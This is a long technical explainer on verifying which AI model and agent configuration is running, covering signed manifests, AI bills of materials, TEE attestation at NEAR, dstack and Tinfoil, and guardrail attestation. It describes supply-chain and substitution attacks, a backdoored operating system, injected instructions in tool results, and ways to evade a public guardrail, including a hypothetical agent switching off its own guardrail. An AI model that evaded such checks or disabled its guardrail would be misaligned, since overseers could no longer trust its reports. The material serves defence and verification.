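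An attacker can also delete the signature file, which works against any system that logs a warning and continues. Kliukovkin (2026) argues in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that a missing signature, or any other error in the check, must stop the model from starting. Another attack is to serve an older release that the same publisher signed, perhaps one with a known weakness. To prevent this, engineers have to specify the version they want as well as the signer.

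A manifest also protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers commonly sign the weights but leave out templates and configuration files, which they treat as code that anyone may adjust. If the manifest listed only the two shards, verification would still pass with the edited template. Signing the whole release and checking all of it at inference time blocks the attack the paper studies.

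### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA signs the models in NGC, its own catalogue. Google's security team has built a prototype with Kaggle, a site where people share models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) explains that the prototype automatically signs each upload under the uploader's account and shows visitors whether the signature is valid.

Checking model signatures has lagged behind signing. Kliukovkin, who contributes to the open-source serving platform KServe, reported in July 2026 that operators still had to set up checks by hand where they serve models. *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents a Sigstore add-on for this, but it checks only the workloads that an operator has marked. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe's download step.

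How much time hashing adds depends on when it happens. In Kliukovkin's tests, a 140-gigabyte download took about 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%, because the processor hashes faster than the disk and network deliver data. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because everything had to be read from disk again. The tests ran on one rented server with a modest disk, so times will differ on other machines, but there seems little reason to hash in a second pass.

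### What a bill of materials adds

The seller's engineers can use a matching hash to confirm that they have the right file, but not to learn what data went into the model, what its licence allows or which older model it came from. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory that records such facts. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both began as formats for inventories of ordinary software.

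CycloneDX's current version, 1.7, became an international standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). A model's entry can list its ancestors, architecture, training datasets, test results and known limitations. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes a fictional text-to-speech model with a word error rate of 3.2% and warns that it performs badly outside English. The example includes no hash of the model file, so a reader couldn't tell whether a particular file was the one described.

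The AI profile of SPDX 3.0.1 also documents architecture, training methods, performance and dependencies, among other things, and a companion profile does the same for datasets. A conforming record must state exactly one concluded licence for each AI package, but *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* shows fields such as limitations and energy use as optional. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) reports that few tools could generate these records automatically, and presents a new one.

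Some training data is too sensitive to publish. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) therefore recommends recording a dataset's identifier, hash and access rules instead of its contents.

Build provenance describes how a file was made. The usual framework is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), whose claims are written as in-toto statements. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), such a claim records who ran the build, with which instructions, parameters and environment variables, and the hashes of everything the build drew on. If the valve seller trains its model further on sales transcripts, the training service could sign a statement that links the hash of the new weights to the hashes of the old weights and the transcripts. A buyer could then trace the new model back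 to the original publisher's manifest.

All of this depends on the signer telling the truth. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) leaves each user to decide which signers to believe, and to trust a signer less if one of its claims turns out to be false. This is reasonable for a publisher with a reputation, but helps less with a seller nobody has dealt with before.

### Compressed copies

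Many people who run open models on their own computers use a compressed version, often made by a third party, instead of the files the publisher signed. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 198 repositories that contained weights among Hugging Face's 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for such versions. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and get the same bytes, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment.

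Some of these files can still be reproduced. Liu and Tsai took four repositories from one compressor and tried to rebuild two files from each. Following the model cards alone, they reproduced none of the four 4-bit files. They then supplied two missing details: the precision chosen for each part of the model, and a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds. With both, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors. Fixing the compiler setting had almost no effect on quality in the one model they tested for it.

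The compressor could sign its own file, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest compressor can sign a sabotaged file just as easily. They propose that the compressor sign a manifest of its inputs, so that anyone can repeat the compression. Until compressors do this, a seller that runs a 4-bit copy of a signed model can't use the publisher's signature to prove that the copy came from that model.

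### What governments ask for

Official guidance on AI inventories is recent and mostly voluntary. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. It grouped them under the inventory itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The inventory should list each model's name, version, producer and hash. Whoever compiles it should mark the hash "unknown" if they can't get the model file. The group considered adding a field for how autonomously a system acts because of AI agents, but decided against it.

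The American cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from 13 other countries updated their guidance for all software in July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds component hashes and the author's signature but no fields specific to AI. Under the guidance, SBOM authors should also distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding, which would help a buyer whose seller is secretive. The guidance creates no new requirements, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

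### From a model to an agent

A manifest for the valve seller's agent would have to cover its prompts, tools and settings as well as its model, and it can identify some of these parts much more precisely than others.

| Part of the agent | What a manifest can hold | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, serving program, price filter | Hash of each file | Nothing, if the machine loads these files |
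| System prompt and starting memory | Hash of the text | Memories the agent adds as it works |
| Tool definitions | Hash of the names, descriptions and input formats | The program behind a remote tool |
| Software dependencies | Exact versions and hashes | Code the agent downloads while running |
| Sampling settings | The values | Settings that a request can override |
| Model behind another company's API | The provider and the model's name | The model |

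If the seller doesn't want to publish its prompt, it can put only the prompt's hash in the manifest and show the text to an auditor, who can confirm that the two match. The buyer then has to rely on the auditor's judgment of whether the prompt tells the agent not to invent stock levels.

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 extend these inventories to agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) outlines an "Agent Bill of Materials" that adds system prompts, initial memory and tool servers to the usual software and model entries. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) focuses on skills, the add-on packages that give an agent new abilities, and records each skill's hash, permissions and dependencies in a document compatible with CycloneDX 1.6. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) records an agent's permissions and the points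 where a human must approve its actions, because hashes don't show whether, for example, an agent may place an order without approval. It links to other inventories for the components. CycloneDX has announced similar entries for version 2.0, planned for autumn 2026, which would record an agent's permitted and observed behavior.

Other designs tie a manifest to a particular agent. *AgentHub* (2025), a prototype registry, stores each manifest under its own hash. It first converts the manifest to a standard form, because copies that list the same facts in a different order would otherwise have different hashes. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) puts a hash of the agent's complete tool configuration into its digital certificate, so the configuration no longer matches the certificate if the seller adds a tool. In *InterSAGE* (2026), each signed manifest for a skill or tool names the agent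 it belongs to, so another agent can't present a copy as its own.

### A model known only by an alias

Many agents don't hold any weights. They call a model through another company's API and identify it by a name such as "large-latest". This name is an alias that the provider can point at a new model at any time. The seller can hash the alias, but the hash stays the same when the provider replaces the model.

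A hash pins a file only if somebody can obtain the file and hash it again, and an API customer receives no file. Downloaded models can also have changeable names, as when a model hub moves a label to a new revision, but the user can compare the files with the expected hash. Kliukovkin adds that this comparison must use the downloaded bytes, because the label may move between an earlier check and the download.

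A dated model name is better than "large-latest" if the provider promises never to reuse it, but this depends on the provider keeping that promise. The accurate entry for the model's hash is the G7's "unknown". The survey's Agent Bill of Materials would also allow an attestation certificate in place of a weight hash, but the provider would have to supply the certificate.

### From a manifest to reference values

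Even a complete and accurate manifest describes only what a publisher released or an operator declared, not what is running. Otsuka and colleagues point out that model cards, the descriptions publishers issue with their models, give no cryptographic guarantee that a deployed model is the one described. Verification before loading protects the seller from a bad download, but the manufacturer negotiating with the seller can't see whether the seller ran the check.

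Remote attestation can supply the missing evidence, and the publisher's signed manifest can supply the reference value for the weights. *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a talk by Trzupek for the certificate company DigiCert, gives the example of a hospital scanner with a diagnostic model. To confirm that the hospital runs the approved version, the regulator checks that the hash in the attestation matches the hash of the version it approved.

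The two hashes may not be directly comparable, because an OMS manifest has a separate hash for each file, while a measurement register holds a single combined value. The buyer has to check the machine's log against the register, then look up each model file's hash in the manifest. This works only if both sides hashed the same files in the same way. Firmware makers already have standard formats for publishing reference values, but Trzupek lists formats for weights and adapters (small add-ons that modify a model) among the gaps that standards bodies still need to fill.

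Only the seller can supply reference values for the system prompt and the price filter, since nobody else publishes them. If these values match the attestation evidence, the manufacturer knows that the seller loaded the prompt and filter it declared. The manufacturer, or an auditor it trusts, still has to read the filter's code and test it to establish whether it keeps one customer's prices hidden from another.

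## NEAR AI Cloud and dstack: hashing a model, its server and its settings into evidence

NEAR AI Cloud sells access to open-weight models that run inside TEEs, and publishes the attestation evidence for them. Unlike an ordinary reseller's customers, its customers can compare hashes of the software behind the API with values they obtained elsewhere. The service runs on dstack, open-source software that starts ordinary containers inside Intel TDX virtual machines. Phala, which also sells attested inference, uses dstack too.

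Suppose the valve seller's agent sends its prompts to an open-weight model hosted on NEAR AI Cloud. The seller is now the customer, and its own software acts as the verifier.

### What the machine records as it starts

dstack fills TDX's five measurement registers, called MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR3, in the order in which the machine starts.

| Part of the system | Where its hash or state appears |
|---|---|
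| Initial contents, mainly the virtual firmware | MRTD |
| Virtual hardware: processors, memory, devices | RTMR0 |
| Linux kernel | RTMR1 |
| Kernel options, including the hash of the operating system's files, and the start-up file system | RTMR2 |
| Container file, and through it the model server and its options | RTMR3 |
| Graphics processors | A separate report, which NVIDIA's service checks |
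| Key that signs the answers, and the customer's nonce | The quote's report-data field |

The container file, or compose file, lists the containers to start, with the software image and start options for each. dstack hashes this file to produce the compose hash, which identifies the application. *Phala dstack*, a 2025 outside audit by zkSecurity, reports that dstack records the compose hash in RTMR3 before the machine generates or receives its keys for stored data and encrypted connections.

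The model server is one of the listed containers, and the file must identify its image by hash. Phala's *Chain of Trust* warns that changeable labels such as "latest" would make the compose hash meaningless. With hashes in the file, the machine can reject an image that doesn't match, even if an attacker controls the server that stores the images.

RTMR3 also records other facts, such as the identity of the service that hands out keys, so a verifier can't compare it directly with a compose hash. Phala's *MR-CONFIG-ID Tutorial* gives the procedure. The verifier replays the machine's log, which has ten events in the tutorial's example, and extends a register that starts at zero with one digest per event:

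digest = SHA384(type || ":" || name || ":" || payload)

If the final value equals the RTMR3 in the quote, the verifier can read the compose hash from the log. The tutorial also describes a shortcut, which is to put the compose hash in the quote's MRCONFIGID field and compare that field with the expected value. NEAR AI uses this shortcut in its verification scripts. Phala's *Attestation Fields* says that MRCONFIGID is usually all zeros on dstack, so a client that deals with several providers needs both methods.

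### From the machine to one answer

Before sending a prompt, the seller's software generates a random 32-byte nonce and requests evidence from NEAR. NEAR returns a TDX quote, a GPU report and the compose file. The software checks the quote against Intel's certificates, forwards the GPU report to NVIDIA's checking service, and confirms that both contain its nonce. It then hashes the compose file and compares the result with the value in the quote.

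The 64-byte report-data field connects this evidence to the answers. Software inside the machine fills the field before the hardware signs the report. In the version of NEAR's check that also covers the TLS connection, the first 32 bytes are a hash of the address of the key that signs answers and the connection's public key. The other 32 bytes are the nonce.

The seller now sends its prompt and gets an answer. It also fetches a signature, which covers this text:

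model name : SHA256(request) : SHA256(response)

The software rebuilds the text from the bytes it sent and received, and checks that the signature came from the key in the evidence. BitRouter, an independent project that has written its own verifier for NEAR, found that NEAR's gateway reformats messages, which changes their hashes. A customer who wants to check answers therefore has to call the model's own endpoint.

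Phala's service issues similar signed receipts. Phala tells developers that the quote describes its gateway, not every model behind it. The evidence for those models depends on which company runs them.

NEAR links the GPU report to the CPU's evidence by using the same nonce for both. Other designs link them more closely. At Tinfoil, another seller of attested inference, the software that starts a machine checks each GPU and aborts if one fails. Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* explains that a customer who checks the CPU's evidence also indirectly checks the GPUs, because the CPU has measured that software. There is no common format for linking CPU and GPU evidence yet. IETF's *AIR v1* (2026), a draft standard for receipts that cover a single inference, leaves out receipts that combine the two.

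### A genuine machine running the wrong software

BitRouter's code will not run unless the customer has supplied a list of acceptable applications or images. Without this list, an attacker could rent a genuine TDX server, run a malicious model on it, and pass every other check.

BitRouter also compares MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2 with reference values, because checking the compose hash against a list of acceptable ones is not enough. Software inside the virtual machine writes to RTMR3, so a malicious operating system could record the compose hash of an acceptable application there and then start something else. It can't do the same to the other four registers, because firmware fills them before the operating system gets control. BitRouter also rejects machines whose processor firmware is out of date, even though Intel's signature on their quotes is valid. According to comments in BitRouter's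 code, an earlier version lacked both checks and would have approved machines with either problem.

Since August 2026, Intel's attestation service has also checked NEAR's machines and issued a signed token for those that pass. NEAR AI (2026) presents this as a way to stop relying on an operator that checks itself. It helps a customer who can't check a quote, but the token confirms that the machine is a genuine TDX environment with up-to-date components, which the attacker's rented server would also be. The customer still has to compare the application with a reference value.

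### Measuring the weights

A compose file might set the model server to download "example-lab/negotiator-70b" when it starts. dstack hashes the name but not the weights, so the compose hash stays the same if the publisher uploads new weights under that name and the server loads them at its next restart. An alias in a manifest has the same weakness, but the hardware signature makes this evidence look more convincing. To prevent the substitution, the compose file can give the exact revision and the expected hash, and the measured software must reject files that don't match.

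NEAR says its scripts verify a "model hash", among other things. The checks it describes cover the compose file and the container images, but none hashes the weight files separately. How precisely the checks identify the weights therefore depends on what the compose file and images contain.

The simplest way to measure weights is to hash the whole file once, as the machine copies it into protected memory, and extend a register with the result. The disk is outside the TEE, so if the software hashes the file there and reads it again later, whoever controls the host can change it in between. A single hash is available only after the whole file has loaded.

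Tinfoil (2026) uses a hash tree instead. Its tool Modelwrap downloads a specific revision of a model, packs it into a read-only disk image and divides the image into blocks of 4 KB, or 4,096 bytes. It hashes each block to 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit in another 4 KB block. It then hashes those blocks in the same way, and repeats this until only one block is left. For 400 GB of weights, the numbers are as follows.

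| Level | Number of 4 KB blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights | 97,656,250 |
| First level of hashes | 762,940 |
| Second level | 5,961 |
| Third level | 47 |
| Fourth level | 1 |

The hash of the last block is the 32-byte root hash. A change to any of the 98 million blocks below would change it. The four levels of hashes take up about 3.1 GB, or 0.8% of the model's size, which agrees with the overhead Tinfoil measured.

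When the model server reads a block, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes it and compares the result with the hash stored in the first level. It then hashes the block containing that stored hash and checks the result against the second level, and so on up to the root. This takes five hash computations instead of 98 million. If any hash doesn't match, the model server gets a read error instead of the data. The server needs no changes because it reads this disk like any other.

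The root hash must be in the evidence before any weights load. Tinfoil writes it into a configuration file and puts that file's hash in the kernel's start-up options, which the CPU measures. The machine checks the file against this hash as it starts, and dm-verity then checks the weights against the root hash in the file. A customer can rely on the weights because the evidence covers both the expected hash and the code that enforces it.

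Anyone can run Modelwrap on the same public revision and get the same root hash, so the reference value needn't come from Tinfoil. They have to build the disk image themselves, because the root hash can't be compared with the per-file hashes in a publisher's signed manifest. Building the image took 13 minutes and 25 seconds for the 554 GB Kimi K2 model. If the weights are private, an outsider can check only whether the root hash has changed.

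Checking every read slows start-up. In Tinfoil's tests, loading from a fast disk took about 80% longer, although a newer version of Linux should reduce the delay. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the model runs at full speed.

### Miller's registry and the substitution of 5 May 2026

Few customers will replay an event log or rebuild a disk image. Andrew Miller, one of several volunteers who audit these services, runs a public registry called *Is private inference real yet?*, which requests and checks evidence from four providers every day. Each row covers one model. Separate columns record whether the nonce came back, the TDX quote verified, the report data contained the key, the GPU passed, the signing address derived from that key, the evidence committed to a compose hash, and a server behind a gateway supplied its own evidence. Another column turns green if the model passed every check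 required for its type of service.

In a snapshot from about May 2026, the only green row of 22 was for a GLM-5 model at Venice. Four NEAR models passed every check except the one on the server behind the gateway. All six Tinfoil rows were empty, at least two of them because the connection failed, so a missing result may reflect a temporary problem with the probe.

The registry also includes a rating for each provider, based on human review of the code and configuration. Stage 1 requires, among other things, public records of what ran, code measurements that outsiders can reproduce, notice of upgrades and no backdoors. Providers that don't meet the Stage 1 requirements are rated Stage 0.

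| Provider | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI, with a strict client | Stage 1 | Changes of compose hash appear on a public blockchain, and the client refuses a new one until someone has reviewed it |
| RedPill, models hosted by Phala | Stage 0 | The operator could log in to the machines |
| RedPill, models hosted by Chutes | Stage 0 | The evidence lacks a GPU result and a compose hash |
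| Tinfoil | Stage 1 | The audit found no operator-controlled input that touches the prompt's path |
| Venice | Stage 0 for its instructions to agents, 0 to 1 for its servers | The instructions omit the standard verification steps |

The registry dates its evidence between March and 5 May 2026, well before the breaches at NEAR and Phala that November. Some of its GPU results also deserve less weight than others, because the registry relies on a Phala program that reads tokens from NVIDIA's and Intel's checking services without verifying their signatures.

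The measurements in the RedPill case were accurate. On 5 May 2026, every Phala-hosted model on RedPill ran on a development version of the operating system that accepts remote logins. A start-up script copied a key supplied by the operator into the list of people allowed to log in with full control. The script was in the measured configuration, so anyone who read the evidence could have found the backdoor, but a program that only compared hashes would have accepted the evidence. Phala's own client library verifies the quote without checking whether the operating system is a production or a development version.

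The same day, a strict client for NEAR requested DeepSeek-V3.1, but Qwen3.5-122B-A10B answered. The client, an addition to an open-source agent program called Hermes, detected the substitution by comparing the model name in the evidence with the name in the request. The registry describes the substitution as silent and gives no reason for it. NEAR may have retired the DeepSeek model and redirected its traffic, since two other models in the snapshot no longer existed.

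A valid quote would not have revealed the switch. A quote doesn't record which model the customer requested, so a properly configured Qwen server produces one with a genuine signature, a matching nonce, a bound key and an approved compose hash. If the customer keeps one list of acceptable compose hashes for all of NEAR's models, the Qwen server's hash is on it. NEAR's description of its verification scripts doesn't mention comparing model names, and the scripts request DeepSeek-V3.1 by default.

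The name check works only if the service labels its evidence honestly, because the name is an unmeasured field next to the quote. The strict client also checks the evidence against separate reference values for each model, including hashes of the additional container files that NEAR's machines load after the main one. A Qwen server labelled as DeepSeek would fail this check if the two models' files differ and the reference values are correct.

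### System prompts, settings and scaffold code

All of this identifies the model server, but the valve seller's agent may run elsewhere, with its prompt, tools and price filter on an ordinary machine. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, points out that protecting one component doesn't automatically protect the others.

NEAR's signature still covers the prompt and the sampling settings, because the seller's scaffold sends both with each request and NEAR signs the request's hash. The seller could later show the full request to an auditor, who would recompute the hash and see which instructions and temperature produced a given answer. But the manufacturer receives its messages from the scaffold, which can change an answer before passing it on or make one up.

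For the evidence to cover the scaffold too, the seller has to run it inside a TEE. Its code is then measured as part of the container image, and the prompt and default settings can go in the image or the compose file. The compose hash can miss values that the operator supplies at start-up. In the RedPill case, it covered the script that installed a login key but not the key itself, and it would also miss a prompt supplied in the same way.

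*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes an approach that needs no special hardware. Each organisation issues identity tokens to its agents, and a token can list the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt. With every request, the agent's host sends a signed report of what the agent is running now. The receiving organisation compares the report with the token and refuses the request if they differ. If someone at the valve seller deletes "do not" from the system prompt, the manufacturer's proxy can refuse the agent's next request.

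Nguyen and Husain tested such checks in a simulation, using five models, five wordings of each attack and three repetitions. The checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 0% to 100% for a swapped model, from 27% to 100% for an edited system prompt, and from about 80% to 100% for a replaced tool. The swapped model was never stopped without a defence because the substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the job. The whole set of checks, including those on identity and permissions, took about 174 microseconds per request.

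These perfect scores came from a simulation in which the check ran in the same process as the agent and compared the agent's actual settings with the approved ones, so it could hardly miss a difference. It recognised tools by module and function name, so it would presumably have missed an edit that kept those names. It also ran only once, when a request entered the simulated network, and didn't examine agents that the request reached later. The experiment didn't test the released software, in which one organisation checks another's report.

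A larger limit is that the host writes the report. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their system can't detect a false report from a compromised host. In the valve negotiation, the seller controls the host and also issues the token that lists the approved values. The checks therefore protect an honest seller from intruders and careless staff, but a dishonest seller can pass them all. The manufacturer would at least have a signed false statement to show an arbitrator.

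*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that uses hardware evidence for the whole agent. Its Trusted Agent Platform puts many agents in one protected virtual machine. Giving each agent its own virtual machine was too slow and limiting, because each one took about 18 seconds to start and AMD's technology allows about 500 per server. Omega uses privilege levels in AMD's hardware to isolate the agents from the software that supervises them, and separate memory spaces to isolate them from each other.

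Omega splits attestation into a part that rarely changes and a part that changes with every task. On first contact, the user checks the platform using a quote whose report data covers the user's nonce, the GPU's report and the platform's encryption key. When an application first runs, the platform hashes its agent code, model, any adapters and the policy that limits its tool calls, and stores these hashes in protected memory. After each task, it hashes the input, the user's policy and the result, and returns them with the stored hashes. If the seller ran its agent this way, a change to the model or the scaffold would show up in the report for the next answer, without a restart or a full recheck of the machine.

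### What changes after loading

Omega assumes that a component still matches its measurement after the platform has validated it, and doesn't try to defend against later compromise. Most agents are also meant to change as they work, which makes it hard to say in advance what their state should be.

Memory is one source of change. An agent that remembers last week's offer loads text that didn't exist when the reference values were computed. Hardware can protect this text from tampering but can't establish that it is true. Omega encrypts each memory entry and numbers it with a counter that only goes up, so the cloud operator can't restore an older copy unnoticed. Tinfoil's optional storage volumes lack this protection and are outside the measurement. Someone who controls the disk could restore Monday's copy, and the agent would forget a price it promised on Tuesday.

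Tool results also arrive after the measurement. NEAR offers a web search that runs inside the protected machine, so the evidence can cover the code that sends the query but not the pages that come back. Those pages may contain hidden instructions. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, agents resisted such instructions about half the time, whether or not the checks on model, tools and prompt were on.

The weights can change too. A planned update is visible if it requires a restart, because new weights have a new root hash, which changes the measured configuration. But some model servers can replace weights while running. A hash tree checks only what the machine reads from disk, so loading new weights into GPU memory over the network would change neither the root hash nor the registers. SGLang, a model server that NEAR uses, has a route for such updates. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*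 (Miller, 2026) reports that an attacker who reached SGLang's administrative routes in November 2026 ran code inside attested machines.

A system prompt is even easier to replace. If the scaffold reads its prompt from a database for each request, the seller can edit the rule about stock levels between two messages, and a new quote will still contain the old measurements. dstack lets applications extend RTMR3 while they run, so the scaffold could add the hash of every new prompt before using it, and the manufacturer would see the change in the next quote. An auditor would first have to read the scaffold's code and confirm that it cannot load a prompt without recording it.

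## Proof-of-Guardrail: attesting a public wrapper around a private agent

An auditor has to read a scaffold's code to confirm that it records every prompt, but the valve seller may refuse to show that code to anyone, because the system prompt may contain the lowest price the seller will accept and a competitor could copy the rest. If the seller publishes only a hash of the code and prompt, the buyer can compare it with the attestation evidence, but a match shows only that the seller is running whatever it hashed. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that the buyer then has to trust the seller about everything else the program does. The buyer could use the hash to detect a change between two negotiations, but not to tell whether the first version was honest.

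Publishing the hash can also reveal the secret. If the buyer guesses that the prompt is a standard template with one price filled in, it can hash the template with every plausible price and look for a match. Imamura's design assumes that the secret material is too unpredictable to guess this way. A seller can make a short prompt unpredictable by adding a long random string before hashing it.

### A public part and a secret part

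The seller could instead split its agent into a part that anyone can read and a part that stays secret. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes such a design. The public part is a wrapper program, f, which contains a guardrail, g, software that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or answers against safety rules. The secret part, A, is the operator's own agent, including its prompts. The design addresses an operator who claims to run a guardrail but skips, misconfigures or alters it, carelessly or on purpose.

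The operator first loads f into a TEE, which measures it. Only then does f take in A, as a secret input, so A never enters the measurement. When a request x arrives, f runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains an answer r. It then asks the hardware for evidence containing the measurement of f and this value:

d = Hash(x, r)

The user checks that the signature chains to the TEE platform's root, that the measurement matches the public source code of f, and that d matches the request sent and the answer received. Anyone can read in the source that f computes d only after the guardrail has run. The user can therefore conclude that the guardrail ran on this answer without seeing the agent that wrote it.

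The valve seller could put its price filter and its rule against inventing stock levels in the wrapper, and keep its negotiating instructions in A. Sahara AI's web page for the project, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, gives the example of a fictional finance assistant with a hidden prompt to talk up its owner's shares. The wrapper adds a public instruction to give balanced information and checks the facts in each answer. The owner can still put its sales pitch in the secret part, so the model may receive conflicting instructions.

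### The OpenClaw experiment

Jin and colleagues built a prototype around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs tools and answers messages on platforms such as Telegram. They ran it in AWS Nitro Enclaves and used GPT-5.1, called over an API, as the model. A small server inside the enclave is the only model service that OpenClaw can use. It intercepts every input, tool call and output, applies the guardrail, and forwards requests to GPT-5.1. The measurement covers the code that makes these calls but not GPT-5.1 itself.

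The Proof-of-Guardrail paper tests two guardrails. Llama Guard 3-8B is a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and it was also tested behind an outside API. Loki is a fact checker that extracts claims from an answer and searches the web for evidence about them.

The researchers then simulated three attacks, and verification failed every time. Changing a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials) produced a wrong measurement, changing a random byte of the evidence (100 trials) made the signature invalid, and changing the answer shown to the user (100 trials) caused a hash mismatch. This confirms that the prototype works as designed, but the result is expected because hashes and signatures should catch all such changes. In these tests, the researchers did not try to fool the guardrail or break out of the secret part.

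| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Answering the safety test questions | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Answering the factual test questions | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |
| Producing the evidence | | 98 ms | |

Checking the evidence took the user 5 ms. Jin and colleagues attribute the delays to encryption and to the proxies that carry the enclave's network traffic. Response times varied a lot between requests, so the percentages are rough. A Loki check takes about 16 seconds even on an ordinary server, so adding one slows the agent far more than the enclave does.

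The enclave ran on a server type that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small server that can run OpenClaw without an enclave. An enclave needs a larger machine because it has to keep its whole runtime in memory, including a Linux kernel, the software dependencies and buffers. The ratio is large mainly because the small server is so cheap. The difference is about $130 a month, which would matter to a hobbyist but hardly to a firm.

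In the Telegram version, the agent requests evidence by calling a tool. The evidence covers only the answer, so an operator could reuse the answer and its evidence for a different question.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Jin and colleagues measured how often the guardrails make mistakes. Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe content in the test, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Its F1 score, which combines these two kinds of error, was 0.56 out of 1. Loki did better, with an F1 of 0.76 on false statements, but it depends on the web pages it finds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that trusted hardware can ensure that a program fetched data from a particular source, but not that the source is right. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising proof of a guardrail as proof of safety.

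A dishonest operator can also test messages against the guardrail in advance. The guardrail has to be public for its measurement to be meaningful, so the operator can run a private copy, try thousands of phrasings, and put the ones that pass into the agent's secret prompt. Suppose the valve seller's guardrail compares every number in a message with the stock database. The secret prompt could tell the agent to avoid numbers and write that this valve "has never been out of stock". The guardrail would pass the message, and the evidence would still be valid.

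The private agent might also interfere with the wrapper, since both run in the same enclave. If the agent can execute commands there, it could switch off the guardrail or request evidence for an answer that the guardrail never checked. This is a serious concern with OpenClaw, which is designed to run tools. In *ClawGuard*, the announcement of the prototype, Jin says that the guarantee assumes nobody can execute arbitrary commands inside the enclave, and lists stronger limits on execution as future work.

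Jin and colleagues answer the first two objections by advising users to demand proof of a guardrail that researchers consider best practice, based on shared benchmarks and attempts to break it. This would help a buyer who cannot judge a filter's quality. It helps less against an operator who practises evading the guardrail, because a standard guardrail gives every dishonest operator the same target. To prevent interference, they suggest fixing the wrapper's flaws and letting operators supply only prompts and other text that cannot run as code. That seems sound, but it requires all of the scaffold's code to be public, so a seller with secret pricing code would need a different solution.

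### Attesting a property instead of an identity

Someone could inspect the secret code and vouch for it. Sadeghi and Stüble argued in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004) for attesting a platform's properties instead of the exact software on it. Bechtold's *Property-based Remote Attestation* (2005) explains that their mechanisms translate a required property into the configurations that have it. In a simple version, a trusted inspector signs a statement that the program with a given hash has a certain property. An auditor bound to secrecy could sign that the valve seller's scaffold passes every outgoing message through the price filter. The buyer would then check that the seller's machine reports the hash in the signed statement.

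The same year, Haldar and colleagues proposed running the code on a trusted virtual machine that would attest to the code's behavior. Proof-of-Guardrail is closer to this design, with the wrapper in place of the virtual machine.

Imamura observes that an inspector's signature proves only that the inspector signed, not that an inspection took place. The inspector also sees the secret artifact. A public program inside a TEE can do the inspector's job without either problem. It receives the artifact, tests it, and has the hardware sign the result together with the artifact's hash.

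### Laminator

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to model cards. The publisher of an ordinary model card can invent a test score. With Laminator, a Python script runs in an Intel SGX enclave whose measurement covers the script. The script reads a model and a test dataset, computes the accuracy, and places the score and the hashes of the model and dataset in the evidence. Other scripts attest which data and settings produced a model, what proportion of a dataset has some attribute, or which model gave an output.

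A verifier can link these statements through the hashes they share. One statement might show that an answer came from a certain model, another that the same model scored 81% on a standard test, and a third that the model was trained on a certain dataset.

The researchers tested models of up to 14.7 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards, on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. Producing the evidence added at most 0.32% to the time for training, 0.35% for accuracy tests and about 2% for dataset statistics. The relative overhead was much larger for single predictions, because the smallest model took only 0.75 ms per prediction and the evidence took almost 30 ms. The overhead fell to 0.88 ms when the enclave attested a signing key once and then signed each prediction with it.

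Duddu and colleagues stress that such evidence shows which computation ran but doesn't show that it was correct. For example, if a privacy-protecting training method has a bug, the evidence shows that the buggy method ran.

### Attestable Audits

An auditor may also need to keep its test questions secret, since a provider that sees them can train its model to pass. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that hides the model from the auditor and the test from the provider.

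An enclave starts from a public image, generates a key pair and puts the public key in its evidence. The provider and the auditor both check this evidence, then encrypt the weights and the tests so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, which keeps untrusted code from tampering with the result, and publishes one overall score in a transparency log. The evidence accompanying the score contains the hashes of the model and the audit.

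When the provider later offers the model to users, a second enclave includes the logged records in its own evidence and shuts down if the weights it receives have a different hash. Each answer comes with evidence that binds the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

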